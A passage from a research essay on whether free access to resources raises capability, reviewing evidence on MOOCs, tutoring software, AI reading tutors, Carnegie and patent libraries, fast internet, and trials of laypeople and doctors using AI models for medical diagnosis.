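Most learners did not come back for a second course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another Harvard or MIT course the following year. The figure was 12% for the largest group, which started in 2015–16, and lower still for the next. This is harder to explain by learners' intentions, because someone who samples a lecture and likes it has good reason to sample another free one.

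MOOCs also did little for the countries their advocates most hoped to help. In 2017–18, people in the most developed countries, as ranked by the United Nations, made 56% of registrations and earned 69% of certificates. People in the least developed group made 3% of registrations and earned 298 of the nearly 21,000 certificates. By then a certificate usually cost money, so the figures partly reflect who could pay. But even in 2013–14, when free certificates were common, people in the least developed group earned fewer than 2% of them.

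The same pattern appears within the United States. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) studied 68 Harvard and MIT courses from 2012 to 2014, matching the addresses of 164,198 American participants to neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. The median household income in participants' neighbourhoods was about $69,600, some $12,000 above the national average. Among participants aged 13 to 17, whom advocates had hoped to draw into science and technology, the difference was $23,000. An extra $20,000 in neighbourhood income went with 27% higher odds of taking part, and an extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood went with 69% higher odds.

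Once people had enrolled, their background mattered much less. Across all ages, participants from richer neighbourhoods were only slightly more likely to earn a certificate. But teenagers with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate compared with others of the same age in the same course. An adult who has found and joined a Harvard course has already shown much of the initiative it takes to finish, while a teenager may still depend on a parent who knows what the course is for and asks how it is going.

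These are correlations, and a certificate is only a rough sign of learning. Hansen and Reich could not test whether MOOCs widened the gap between richer and poorer Americans. They concluded that the data looked more like a "rising tide" than a closing gap, with everyone gaining but the advantaged gaining more.

By 2018 the MOOC companies were moving towards people who could pay. edX had begun charging for some previously free material and had announced online master's degrees, which cost more than $20,000 at some universities. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente predicted that the industry would settle for serving people who were already educated, and so far it mostly has. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold edX to 2U, which ran online degrees for universities and went through bankruptcy in 2024. In December 2025 Coursera, the largest MOOC company, agreed to merge with Udemy, which sells job-skills training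 to individuals and employers. MIT now offers its online courses through MIT Learn, where an AI assistant recommends courses and helps people work through the material in some of them. The assistant may help people who get stuck, but it can't do much for the half of enrollees who never open the course.

### Practice software

Adults choose to join a MOOC, whereas schools assign mathematics software to whole classes. Laurence Holt, an education adviser, found that assigning the software has mostly not led students to use it enough. His Education Next article, *The 5 Percent Problem*, examines studies of several popular programs that reported gains of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations "for students who used the program as recommended". Typically only around 5% of students had done so, and the studies usually gave that share in a footnote, if at all.

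The largest gain came from a study of 99 school districts by researchers at Khan Academy, which recommends at least 30 minutes a week. Only 4.7% of students met that standard, and they gained 0.26 standard deviations. If the other 95.3% gained nothing, the average gain over all students was

0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations

A gain that small would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.5th. It would be very hard to detect in a national test, which may be why American mathematics scores have not risen as such programs have spread.

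Even 0.012 may be too high. Hilary Yamtich, an Oakland teacher who ran her own study, pointed out to Holt that motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. If half of the 0.26 came from their motivation rather than the program, the program's average effect would be 0.006.

The assumption that everyone else gained nothing, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because a student who practises for 20 minutes a week presumably learns something. If the other 95.3% gained only 0.02 standard deviations each, that would add 0.019 to the average, more than the 0.012 from the heavy users. So 0.012 is only a rough illustration, and a trial that measured the effect of the offer would be a much better guide.

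Holt lists several reasons why so few students use the programs enough. Not all children have parents who make them do homework. The programs may also suit strong students better. Stacy Marple, a researcher who observed classrooms, watched a seventh-grader click through every answer to a problem with the instruction to "isolate the variable". The girl didn't know what that meant and couldn't look it up in the program. In another class, students avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and deducted points.

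Students may have less say over how much they use a program than these examples suggest. A Harvard study of DreamBox, a rival program, found that differences in use had more to do with teachers and schools than with students' preferences. A seven-year-old who never opens the program may have a teacher who never sets aside time for it, in which case it is the school that is failing to take up the resource.

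### AI tutors in two school districts

AI tutors can explain things in many ways and respond to what a child says, so they might hold students' attention better than older software. In *Access is Not Enough*, a Stanford team (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) set out to study how a human helper would affect the use of an AI reading tutor, and found that hardly anyone was using it. They ran two randomised trials in the 2024–25 school year. The first involved 174 children in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programmes in one American district, and the second involved 181 children in grades 1 to 3 who were supposed to use the tutor during the school day in another district. More than 80% of the children in each trial were economically disadvantaged.

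All the children had the AI tutor, and their schools were supposed to give them at least two 30-minute sessions with it a week. The company behind the tutor said students typically need at least 30 minutes of use a week to begin to benefit. The researchers randomly assigned some children to work in small groups with a human helper. In one district the helpers were staff in the after-school programmes, and in the other they were middle-school students who were good at English. They spent about ten minutes asking the children how they were doing, supported them through 15 minutes on the tutor and ended with a few minutes of reflection, but they did not teach reading.

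| | After-school programmes | During the school day |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the tutor, without a helper | 61% | 53% |
| Average use per week, without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Stories read per week, without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories per week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

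Without a helper, the average child got 7% of the recommended dose in the after-school programmes and 17% in the other district. These averages count children who never logged in as zero, but excluding them raises average use only to about four and ten minutes a week, respectively. Use was low mainly because children used the tutor in only about four weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In those weeks, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes during the school day, which is not far from the target.

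Helpers increased the number of stories children read by 71% in the after-school programmes and by 80% in the other district, where children used the tutor during the school day. These are large relative gains, especially since children with a helper had only half as much time set aside for the tutor. But the absolute gains were tiny, at about 22 extra minutes of use per child after school and 98 during the school day over the whole trial. The 22 minutes could be due to chance, though the extra stories probably were not. A helper did not make children more likely to use the tutor at least once, so the gain came from children who would have logged in anyway.

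Reading scores did not improve. The estimates in the table are slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials tested only the effect of adding a helper, not whether the tutor works. An hour or two of extra practice in a year is also too little to expect a measurable change in a reading test. Carly Robinson, the lead author, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

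The researchers do not know why the children used the tutor so little. Some may have found it dull, or their teachers may have given them more useful work. The differences between sites suggest that adults strongly influenced use. At one school, children without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week, and those with one averaged 27, close to the recommended amount. At the other school in the same district, the averages were three and five minutes. Only 25 children took part at the first school, so the exact numbers mean little, but use of the same software differed greatly between two schools that had agreed to the same schedule.

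The children were also young and had not asked for a tutor, unlike adults who go to an AI model with their own questions. Still, the problem extends beyond one product or age group. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, once hoped that its AI tutor, Khanmigo, would revolutionise education, but according to Chalkbeat, he recently acknowledged that students did not engage with it much. AI models have improved quickly since the trials, and a better tutor might be more fun to use, but only children who log in would discover that.

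### Who benefits

In 1970 Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis. They argued that when the mass media carry more information about a subject, better-off and better-educated people learn it faster, so the knowledge gap between them and everyone else tends to grow. They cited American polls from 1949 to 1965, in which the belief that people would reach the moon spread fastest among the most educated people.

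The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama helped found Microsoft's research lab in Bangalore, where he worked on technology for poor schools and villages. He later drew the broader conclusion, in *Geek Heresy* (2015), that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people and institutions already have but cannot make up for their absence. On this view, a well-run school gains much more from computers than a badly run one, so giving both the same computers widens the gap between them.

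Much of the evidence on uptake fits these claims. Americans in richer neighbourhoods were more likely to join MOOCs. In the Stanford trials, the children who used the AI tutor without a helper tended to be stronger students already and were less likely to be in special education. Holt describes a Washington, DC, study of Zearn, another mathematics program, in which the heaviest users were more likely to come from high-income areas. However, the Khan Academy study found no particular difference between groups of students.

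The evidence on what people gain from using a resource is less favourable to Toyama. In Malawi, where every student offered Wikipedia used it, only those who started below the median improved in English. Hansen and Reich mention that richer children at first watched more *Sesame Street* and learned at least as much from it as poorer children did, but that later researchers found it had narrowed a gap in readiness for school. In Bangalore, neither strong nor weak students gained.

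Weaker learners may gain more because they have more left to learn, provided they know enough to begin. Toyama could answer that the Malawian students were motivated, with exams to pass and little else to read, and that Wikipedia amplified their motivation. That may be true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because almost any result will fit if "capacity" can mean either good marks or the desire for them.

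The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile when uptake is separated from the effect on users. Suppose 40% of strong students use a free tutor and gain 0.1 standard deviations each, while 10% of weak students use it and gain 0.3. Counting users and non-users, the average gain is 0.04 among strong students and 0.03 among weak ones. The gap between the groups grows slightly, even though a weak student who uses the tutor gains three times as much as a strong one. Because strong students are four times as likely to use the tutor, the gap would shrink only if weak students who used it gained more than four times as much as strong students who did.

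An experiment that requires everyone to use an AI tool might find that it most helps the people who are worst at reasoning or least informed. But if the developer then released the tool free to the public, and most of the people who chose to use it were well informed, the people it helped most in the experiment could still fall further behind.

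## Cases where access alone raised capability

Some free resources have helped people without anyone teaching, reminding or paying them to use those resources. Most of the evidence comes from economists who studied whole towns and school districts rather than individual users. They found that libraries led to more inventions, longer schooling and slightly better reading, and that fast internet led to more jobs. These findings are the strongest evidence against the view that access rarely raises capability.

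### Carnegie's libraries

Between 1883 and 1919 Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in the United States. A town had to apply, provide a site and promise to spend at least a tenth of the grant each year on running the library. Towns that managed this were probably doing well already, so comparing them with all other towns would overstate the libraries' effect.

Berkes and Nencka (2020), in *Knowledge Access*, compared towns that built Carnegie libraries with towns that qualified and applied for a grant but never built one. The towns in the second group had received preliminary approval before they turned Carnegie down, according to an earlier draft, *‘Novel’ Ideas* (2019). Patenting followed the same trend in both groups until the libraries were built, then rose faster in the towns that had them. The working paper put the difference at 7 to 11% over the next 20 years.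 The published version put it at 10 to 12%, according to *Public Libraries*, a summary by the library advocacy group EveryLibrary.

The comparison is good but imperfect, because towns had reasons for refusing. Karger (2021), in *Essays on the Measurement of Income in Economic Analysis*, notes that 225 of Carnegie's offers fell through, often because a local philanthropist offered to pay instead, and that towns that refused often built a library soon afterwards. Any of these towns in the comparison group would make Carnegie's libraries look less effective than they were. On the other hand, a town that refused because it would not pay the running costs may have been less ambitious in other ways, which might have reduced its later patenting.

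It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the books. Berkes and Nencka suggest that patrons may have gained from scientific knowledge or from meeting one another. A later American programme provides better evidence on this, because it added a single kind of document to existing libraries.

### Patent libraries

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Before the internet, people could search the full collection of patents only at the Patent Office in the Washington area or at a few designated libraries. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the Midwest and the East. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997.

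Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared 45 of the new patent libraries with 267 libraries in the same states that already held other federal documents and so could probably have joined the programme. In the five years after a patent library opened, people living within 15 miles of it filed about 3.2 more successful patent applications a year per 100,000 residents than expected from the comparison areas, an increase of 18%. Other comparison groups gave increases of between 8% and 20%. The strictest test, which compared places that already had a patent library with places that would get one later, gave 13%.

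Libraries applied to join, but librarians could have timed their applications to a local industrial boom only by predicting it almost to the year, since patenting showed no unusual rise beforehand. Their reasons for applying were often unrelated to local industry, and some mentioned the appeal of the annual training in Washington. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did.

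Furman and colleagues also tested whether reading patents caused the increase. Patenting around the closest comparison libraries did not fall significantly, which suggests that the new libraries did not draw inventors away from nearby towns. Patents by new teams rose by 25%, but patents by established teams and returning solo inventors rose by almost as much, 22%. This suggests that the increase did not come mainly from inventors meeting each other at the libraries.

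Reading patents should help most in fields where they are most informative. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering. A chemical patent usually shows the molecule, whereas patents in other fields can be vague. The increase in patenting was indeed largest in chemistry.

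The most direct evidence comes from the wording of the patents. Inventors who learn from distant patents will probably pick up some of their vocabulary. After a library opened, more local patents contained words that had already appeared in patents elsewhere but never in that region. These patents, together with later local patents that reused the words, accounted for almost 80% of the increase in local patenting. The number of patents containing only locally familiar words did not rise significantly, although it would have if the library had simply taught people how to file.

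The programme was also cheap. In a small survey in the early 1990s, libraries reported spending an average of about $57,000 a year on their patent services, including salaries. An average patent library had about 725,000 people living within 15 miles, so an increase of 3.2 patents per 100,000 people comes to roughly 23 extra patents a year. That is about $2,500 of library spending per extra patent. Including the time and money that inventors chose to spend would add a great deal to this figure.

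### Children and public libraries

Karger studied how Carnegie's libraries affected children by linking boys in early census records to the same men in 1940. He compared brothers, one aged five or younger when their town received its grant and the other older. Brothers share most of the family circumstances that affect schooling.

Boys whose town had a grant by the time they were five got 0.10 more years of schooling, equivalent to one boy in ten staying at school for an extra year. As adults they earned no more in wages but 4% more from other sources, and were more likely to own a farm or do clerical or technical work than to work in a factory or a mine. When Karger reran the analysis as if each grant had arrived 20 years earlier or later, the effect on schooling disappeared, as it should if the grants caused it. A simpler comparison would have overstated the effect. With only basic adjustments,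 boys from towns with grants had 0.57 more years of schooling than other boys, nearly six times the effect Karger found by comparing brothers.

Libraries probably matter less to modern American children, who have many more things to read. *The Returns to Public Library Investment* (Gilpin, Karger and Nencka, 2024) examined the effects of library systems spending at least $200 per local student on new buildings or major renovations. Visits, borrowing by children and children's attendance at library events rose by an average of 5 to 15%. Reading scores in nearby school districts rose by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 50.4th and the 51.6th. The effect on reading was largest after five to seven years, and the evidence on mathematics was mixed.

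Gilpin and colleagues checked for other causes of the rise in reading scores, such as richer families moving in. They found no matching change in the local population or in school spending. Large investments in libraries 30 to 50 miles away had no effect on the scores.

These gains are averages over all the children who were offered a library, including those who never used it. If only one child in ten used the library more, and those children made all the gains, they would each have gained 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. The average gains are too small for most trials to detect. The Bangalore library trial could rule out only gains above 0.13 standard deviations, so its libraries may have helped as much as the American ones.

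Losing a library can lower children's test scores when the next one is far away. From 2008 to 2019, 766 American library outlets closed, including some bookmobiles. *Unequal Access* (Hanzl and Gilpin, 2025) found that closures outside metropolitan areas reduced library visits by about 40%. In school districts within two miles, reading scores fell by 0.021 standard deviations and mathematics scores by 0.046. Closures in metropolitan areas had minimal effects, because the next branch was usually only a mile or two away, compared with 10 to 20 miles in the countryside.

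Oddly, mathematics suffered more than reading. The loss of libraries' computers, homework help and quiet places to work might explain this, but so might some other misfortune in places that were losing their libraries. Hanzl and Gilpin found that local characteristics were stable, which makes the second explanation less likely. High-school graduation rates did not change.

### Fast internet

In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 African countries as undersea cables brought much faster internet. They compared places already linked to the land cable network, which could use the new capacity, with places that were not. Employment rose in the connected places, even among less educated people, and few of the jobs seem to have moved there from elsewhere. Where they had data on firms, they found that more firms opened and existing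 ones became more productive and exported more.

This is a large benefit from access, but only part of it comes from people gaining expertise. Firms can use a fast connection to find customers and suppliers as well as to learn. A person hired by a growing firm benefits even without going online, so less educated workers may have gained without learning anything from the internet.

Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad reported in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015) that broadband in Norway made skilled workers more productive and improved their position in the labour market, while unskilled workers did worse. Broadband helped skilled workers with analysis and problem-solving, and replaced some of the routine tasks that unskilled workers did.

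Cheaper access has helped scientists too. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser, cited by Furman and colleagues, studied science books that became cheaper in America during the Second World War. They found that scientific output rose, particularly in regions where libraries bought the books.

### Why access was enough

In most of these cases, lack of access was the *binding constraint*, the obstacle that was stopping people, so removing it helped even though nothing else changed. A chemist in Honolulu in 1975 could have been curious, persistent and well trained and still had no practical way to search American patents. The benefits of patent libraries faded with distance and were negligible beyond 50 miles, about as far as people would travel. According to a 2018 draft by Furman and colleagues, these benefits ended once the internet arrived, presumably because inventors could then read patents at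 their desks. Wikipedia in Malawi is a similar case, since the students had no other internet access and very little else to read.

Many users also arrived with a problem to solve and enough background to use the answer. In surveys from the 1990s and early 2000s, most users of patent libraries were inventors or entrepreneurs, and the typical user travelled 11 to 20 miles to get there. People who travelled that far to read patents already wanted to know something and had already started, so they were past the steps of the conversion chain at which most users of free courses drop out.

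Access to a public library helped Chester Carlson invent the photocopier. In the 1930s he was a physics graduate with a dull job in patents, and he spent his free time in the library's science reading room researching ideas for a copying machine (New York Public Library, 2009). His breakthrough came from a book called *Photoelectric Phenomena*, which led him to a 30-year-old paper by Einstein. Anyone in New York could have read the same book, but few wanted to build a copying machine, and fewer still could have followed the physics.

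In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied how firms innovate, named this kind of background *absorptive capacity*, a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore helps it understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A firm that stops investing in a field may later miss the developments that matter most to it.

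The antibiotic Zithromax shows how this works. From 1974 the drug company Pfizer tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better version of an existing antibiotic, and by 1980 it was close to giving up. Then some of its chemists, going through documents at the Patent Office, came across a Yugoslav company's patent for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Their years of failed experiments had taught them exactly what to look for. They modified the molecule and applied for their own patent within six months after the Yugoslav one was published. Pfizer later licensed the original, and annual sales of the drug peaked at US$2 billion.

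Cohen and Levinthal also pointed out that not everyone in a firm needs this background. A few employees can follow outside research and explain it to colleagues in terms they understand. The firm's absorptive capacity then depends on those few people and on whether their colleagues listen to them.

### Few-user and most-people outcomes

A handful of people can change the total amount of invention, but the public's understanding of a subject improves noticeably only if a large share of people learn something. The same resource can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by the other.

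Suppose a town of 10,000 people produces five patents a year and then opens a technical library. One per cent of the residents, 100 people, use it. Each of them gains half a standard deviation on a test of technical knowledge, which is a large gain, and between them they produce one extra patent a year. The town's patents rise from five to six, or by 20%. Its average test score rises by

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations

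This would move a resident at the 50th percentile to the 50.2nd. A researcher would have to test more than 600,000 people in each of two groups to detect so small a difference reliably, and that is many times the town's population.

Both results are averages over the same 10,000 people. They look so different because everybody has a test score but almost nobody files a patent, so one more patent is a large percentage increase. Percentage increases in rare achievements can therefore make a resource seem to have affected far more people than it did. In the patent library study, an 18% increase was 3.2 more patents per 100,000 people each year. Even if each extra patent came from a different person, that would be about one resident in 31,000.

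Supporters of early American libraries expected them to improve democracy as well as industry. In 1852, the trustees of the Boston Public Library wanted "the largest possible number of persons" to read about and understand public questions. Kevane and Sundstrom (2016), in *Public libraries and political participation, 1870-1940*, tested whether voter turnout rose after a public library opened in a county, or after a town there received a Carnegie grant. They ran the analysis in 2,240 reasonable ways, and the great majority showed no significant short-term effect. Carnegie's libraries therefore seem to have increased patenting without noticeably raising turnout.

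Turnout is only a rough measure of political understanding, and a better-informed public might vote in the same numbers but choose differently. Kevane and Sundstrom also could not rule out a very small effect, or one that appeared only when children who had used the library grew up. But their kind of analysis can detect an effect on turnout. Earlier researchers had found that a new newspaper raised turnout by about one percentage point, and when Kevane and Sundstrom reanalysed those data in similarly varied ways, more than half of the results were significant. This may be because newspaper readers come across election news without seeking it, while library users have to look for it.

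Some outcomes are hard to classify by how many people used the access. An average gain of 0.10 years of schooling could come from a tenth of boys gaining a year each or from nearly all of them gaining a little, and we can't tell which from Karger's average alone. An outcome that requires only a few people to use the information can also eventually benefit nearly everyone. Millions of people have taken Zithromax without needing to read a patent.

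### Does "rarely" survive?

We cannot tell from these studies how often access is enough, because researchers do not choose resources to study at random. Some libraries also failed to help. Gilpin and colleagues cite a study which found that two new public libraries in Bogotá had no effect on test scores in nearby high schools. The successes did not always come from access alone, either. Patent libraries had to provide trained staff to help people search, Carnegie's towns had to keep funding their libraries, and the modern investments also led to more staff and higher running costs. Still, use was voluntary, and users did most of the work themselves.

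Access alone rarely produces large gains for the average person. The best results here, averaged over everyone offered a resource, are a tenth of a year of schooling and a few hundredths of a standard deviation in reading. These small gains are real, and many trials could not have detected gains of this size, so it would be wrong to conclude that free resources usually achieve nothing.

The claim that access rarely raises capability is weakest for capable people who lack only information. Giving them access has repeatedly worked, and has sometimes led to inventions worth far more than the whole cost of the programme that provided it. But there are fewer such people to reach where the internet has already made patents, papers and textbooks easy to find, and an AI model adds little access to documents there. Unlike a patent library, though, it might explain a chemical patent to an inventor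 who never studied chemistry. The inventor would then need less background to begin, but would still have to describe the problem well and notice if the explanation was wrong.

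## Asking the right question and recognising the right answer

People who take their own problem to an AI model still have to ask well and recognise a good answer. Researchers have tested these two steps by giving people problems that a model can usually solve alone and measuring how well they do with its help. In the largest such trials, members of the public gained little or nothing. Doctors usually gained something, but most still did worse than the model by itself.

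### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms at home, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The three agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

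The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

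| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants named one at most half as often as the models did in conversation. Some of the participants who named one probably knew it already, so participants took up even fewer of the models' good suggestions than this implies.

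These shares multiply like those in the conversion chain. If participants had described every scenario perfectly but still used only half of the good suggestions, about 47% of their final answers would have included a relevant condition. If they had described the scenarios no better but used every good suggestion, 69% would have.

The control group, who had no AI, did better than the people with AI models. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and by that ratio they named one in somewhat under half of their answers. So even perfect descriptions would have done little more than bring the AI users level with the control group. The trial did not show why the control group did better, but one possible reason is that they used familiar methods, while the AI users had to consult the model at least once per scenario.

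For a patient, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, since she can call an ambulance without knowing her diagnosis. Participants chose correctly in about 43% of cases, with no significant difference between those who had AI and those who did not. The models could help less with this choice because they were right only 56.3% of the time on their own. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of 19 studies, likewise found that AI models alone were right in 57.8 to 76.0% of such decisions and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4%. Even a perfect conversation with a model could therefore close only a fairly small gap in accuracy.

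The participants were also not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A real patient has more reason to take care and can press her own stomach when asked where it hurts. But she may be too frightened or unwell to type much.

### Incomplete descriptions

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did, although all 16 had read a full description of the case. Several participants asked mainly narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

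The models did much better with a more forthcoming patient. In one test, another AI model played the patient, using the same scenarios and consulting the same models as the human participants. Its final answers included a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

People leave things out partly because they don't know what matters, and knowing what matters is a large part of expertise. A tenant who writes a page about how rude her landlord is may not mention the date he gave notice. In a small experiment described in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real civil cases for two minutes and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant for advice. The two groups' messages were about equally long, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%.

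Doctors do not expect patients to know what to say, so they ask questions, and much of diagnosis depends on the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one finally accepted.

AI models can ask questions too, and they diagnose better when they do. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of a Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy was 28% higher on average. Versions that followed a doctor's standard questions did not differ significantly in accuracy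 from those that made up their own. The researchers counted a model as accurate if its five best guesses included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician. The trial therefore shows that a model can overcome a poor description, but it doesn't show that users then made better decisions.

Without such instructions, models often answer before asking a clarifying question. In an experiment described in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary AI model asked one in 8% of its first replies. A version designed to ask did so in 88%, and users found it more helpful.

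Newer models ask more questions, but often only after giving advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients whose first messages were vague. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote that she was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, and the advice she received included eating toast and bananas. She was diabetic and had skipped her insulin, which can be fatal, but none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

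When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, none of them gave self-care advice in its first reply. But only one of the three immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication, so the instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. With only four patients, the exact counts mean little, but the order of questions and advice changed in every case.

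### Choosing among suggestions

In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Participants shortened the list to 1.33 conditions on average, but they dropped right answers nearly as readily as wrong ones.

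A wrong suggestion from an AI model reads just like a right one. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could have known that the other had got different advice. Some participants judged the suggestions by how the model sounded, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some of the symptoms and later used them to check what the model suggested, roughly as a good doctor tests a hypothesis.

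Laypeople may have trouble judging even whole answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors rated one chatbot clearly above the others, but the laypeople liked all three about equally. For one chatbot, the answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. The panel was tiny, but the result suggests that if a company improves its model by asking ordinary users which answers they like, its medical advice may not become more accurate.

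### Newer models and a laboratory trial

The three models in Bean and colleagues' trial date from 2024, and current models are far better. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. That is partly right, but much of the newer evidence comes from models answering written cases without a human user.

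Some of these results are poor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases, its advice shifted markedly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same case in 42% of cases, an inconsistency that a user who asks once cannot see.

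Better models could help users with both steps. If a model interviews users well, they don't need to know as much about what to mention, and if it makes fewer wrong suggestions, they don't need to be as good at spotting them. A repeat of the 2024 trial with today's models would therefore probably find a smaller loss. Tests without users can't show how much smaller, since Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people did.

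There is one large trial of novices with 2025 models, though in a very different setting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and people with AI tended to get somewhat further before they stopped.

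A lack of questions does not explain why the novices failed. Everyone had received four hours of training in how to use AI models, and those with access sent an average of 23 messages a day. Usage varied widely, but on the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users were not significantly more successful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handwork is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

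### Doctors with AI advice

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly raise doctors' scores in the best-known early trial, even though doctors know what information matters and can recognise many wrong answers, which should help them get more out of a model than laypeople do. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors complex written cases, along with their usual reference sources, and gave half of the doctors GPT-4 as well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had prompted it badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

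The kind of decision may matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the cases and scoring from Goh's trial but changed how doctors worked with the model. A member of the research team showed the 70 doctors how to paste in the entire case. Some doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The others answered first and pasted in their answers, and the model then explained where it agreed and disagreed with them and why. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after answering, compared with 75% using only ordinary references.

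This suggests that much of the disappointing result in 2024 came from how doctors used GPT-4. But Everett and colleagues did not compare their method directly with an ordinary chat, and the doctors were different people, so we can't tell from the two trials which change helped. The researchers also found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answers influenced the model, even though it was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering them. That would make its second opinion less useful.

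In the most recent of these trials, clinicians did not have to ask the AI anything. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases. After giving their own answer, about half saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated in advance. Their final top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI.

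GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The clinicians fell short mainly because they rejected good advice. In 178 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but clinicians corrected themselves in only 85. In the other 93, GPT-5 had already solved the case and its answer was on the screen, so a poor description of the case cannot explain the error.

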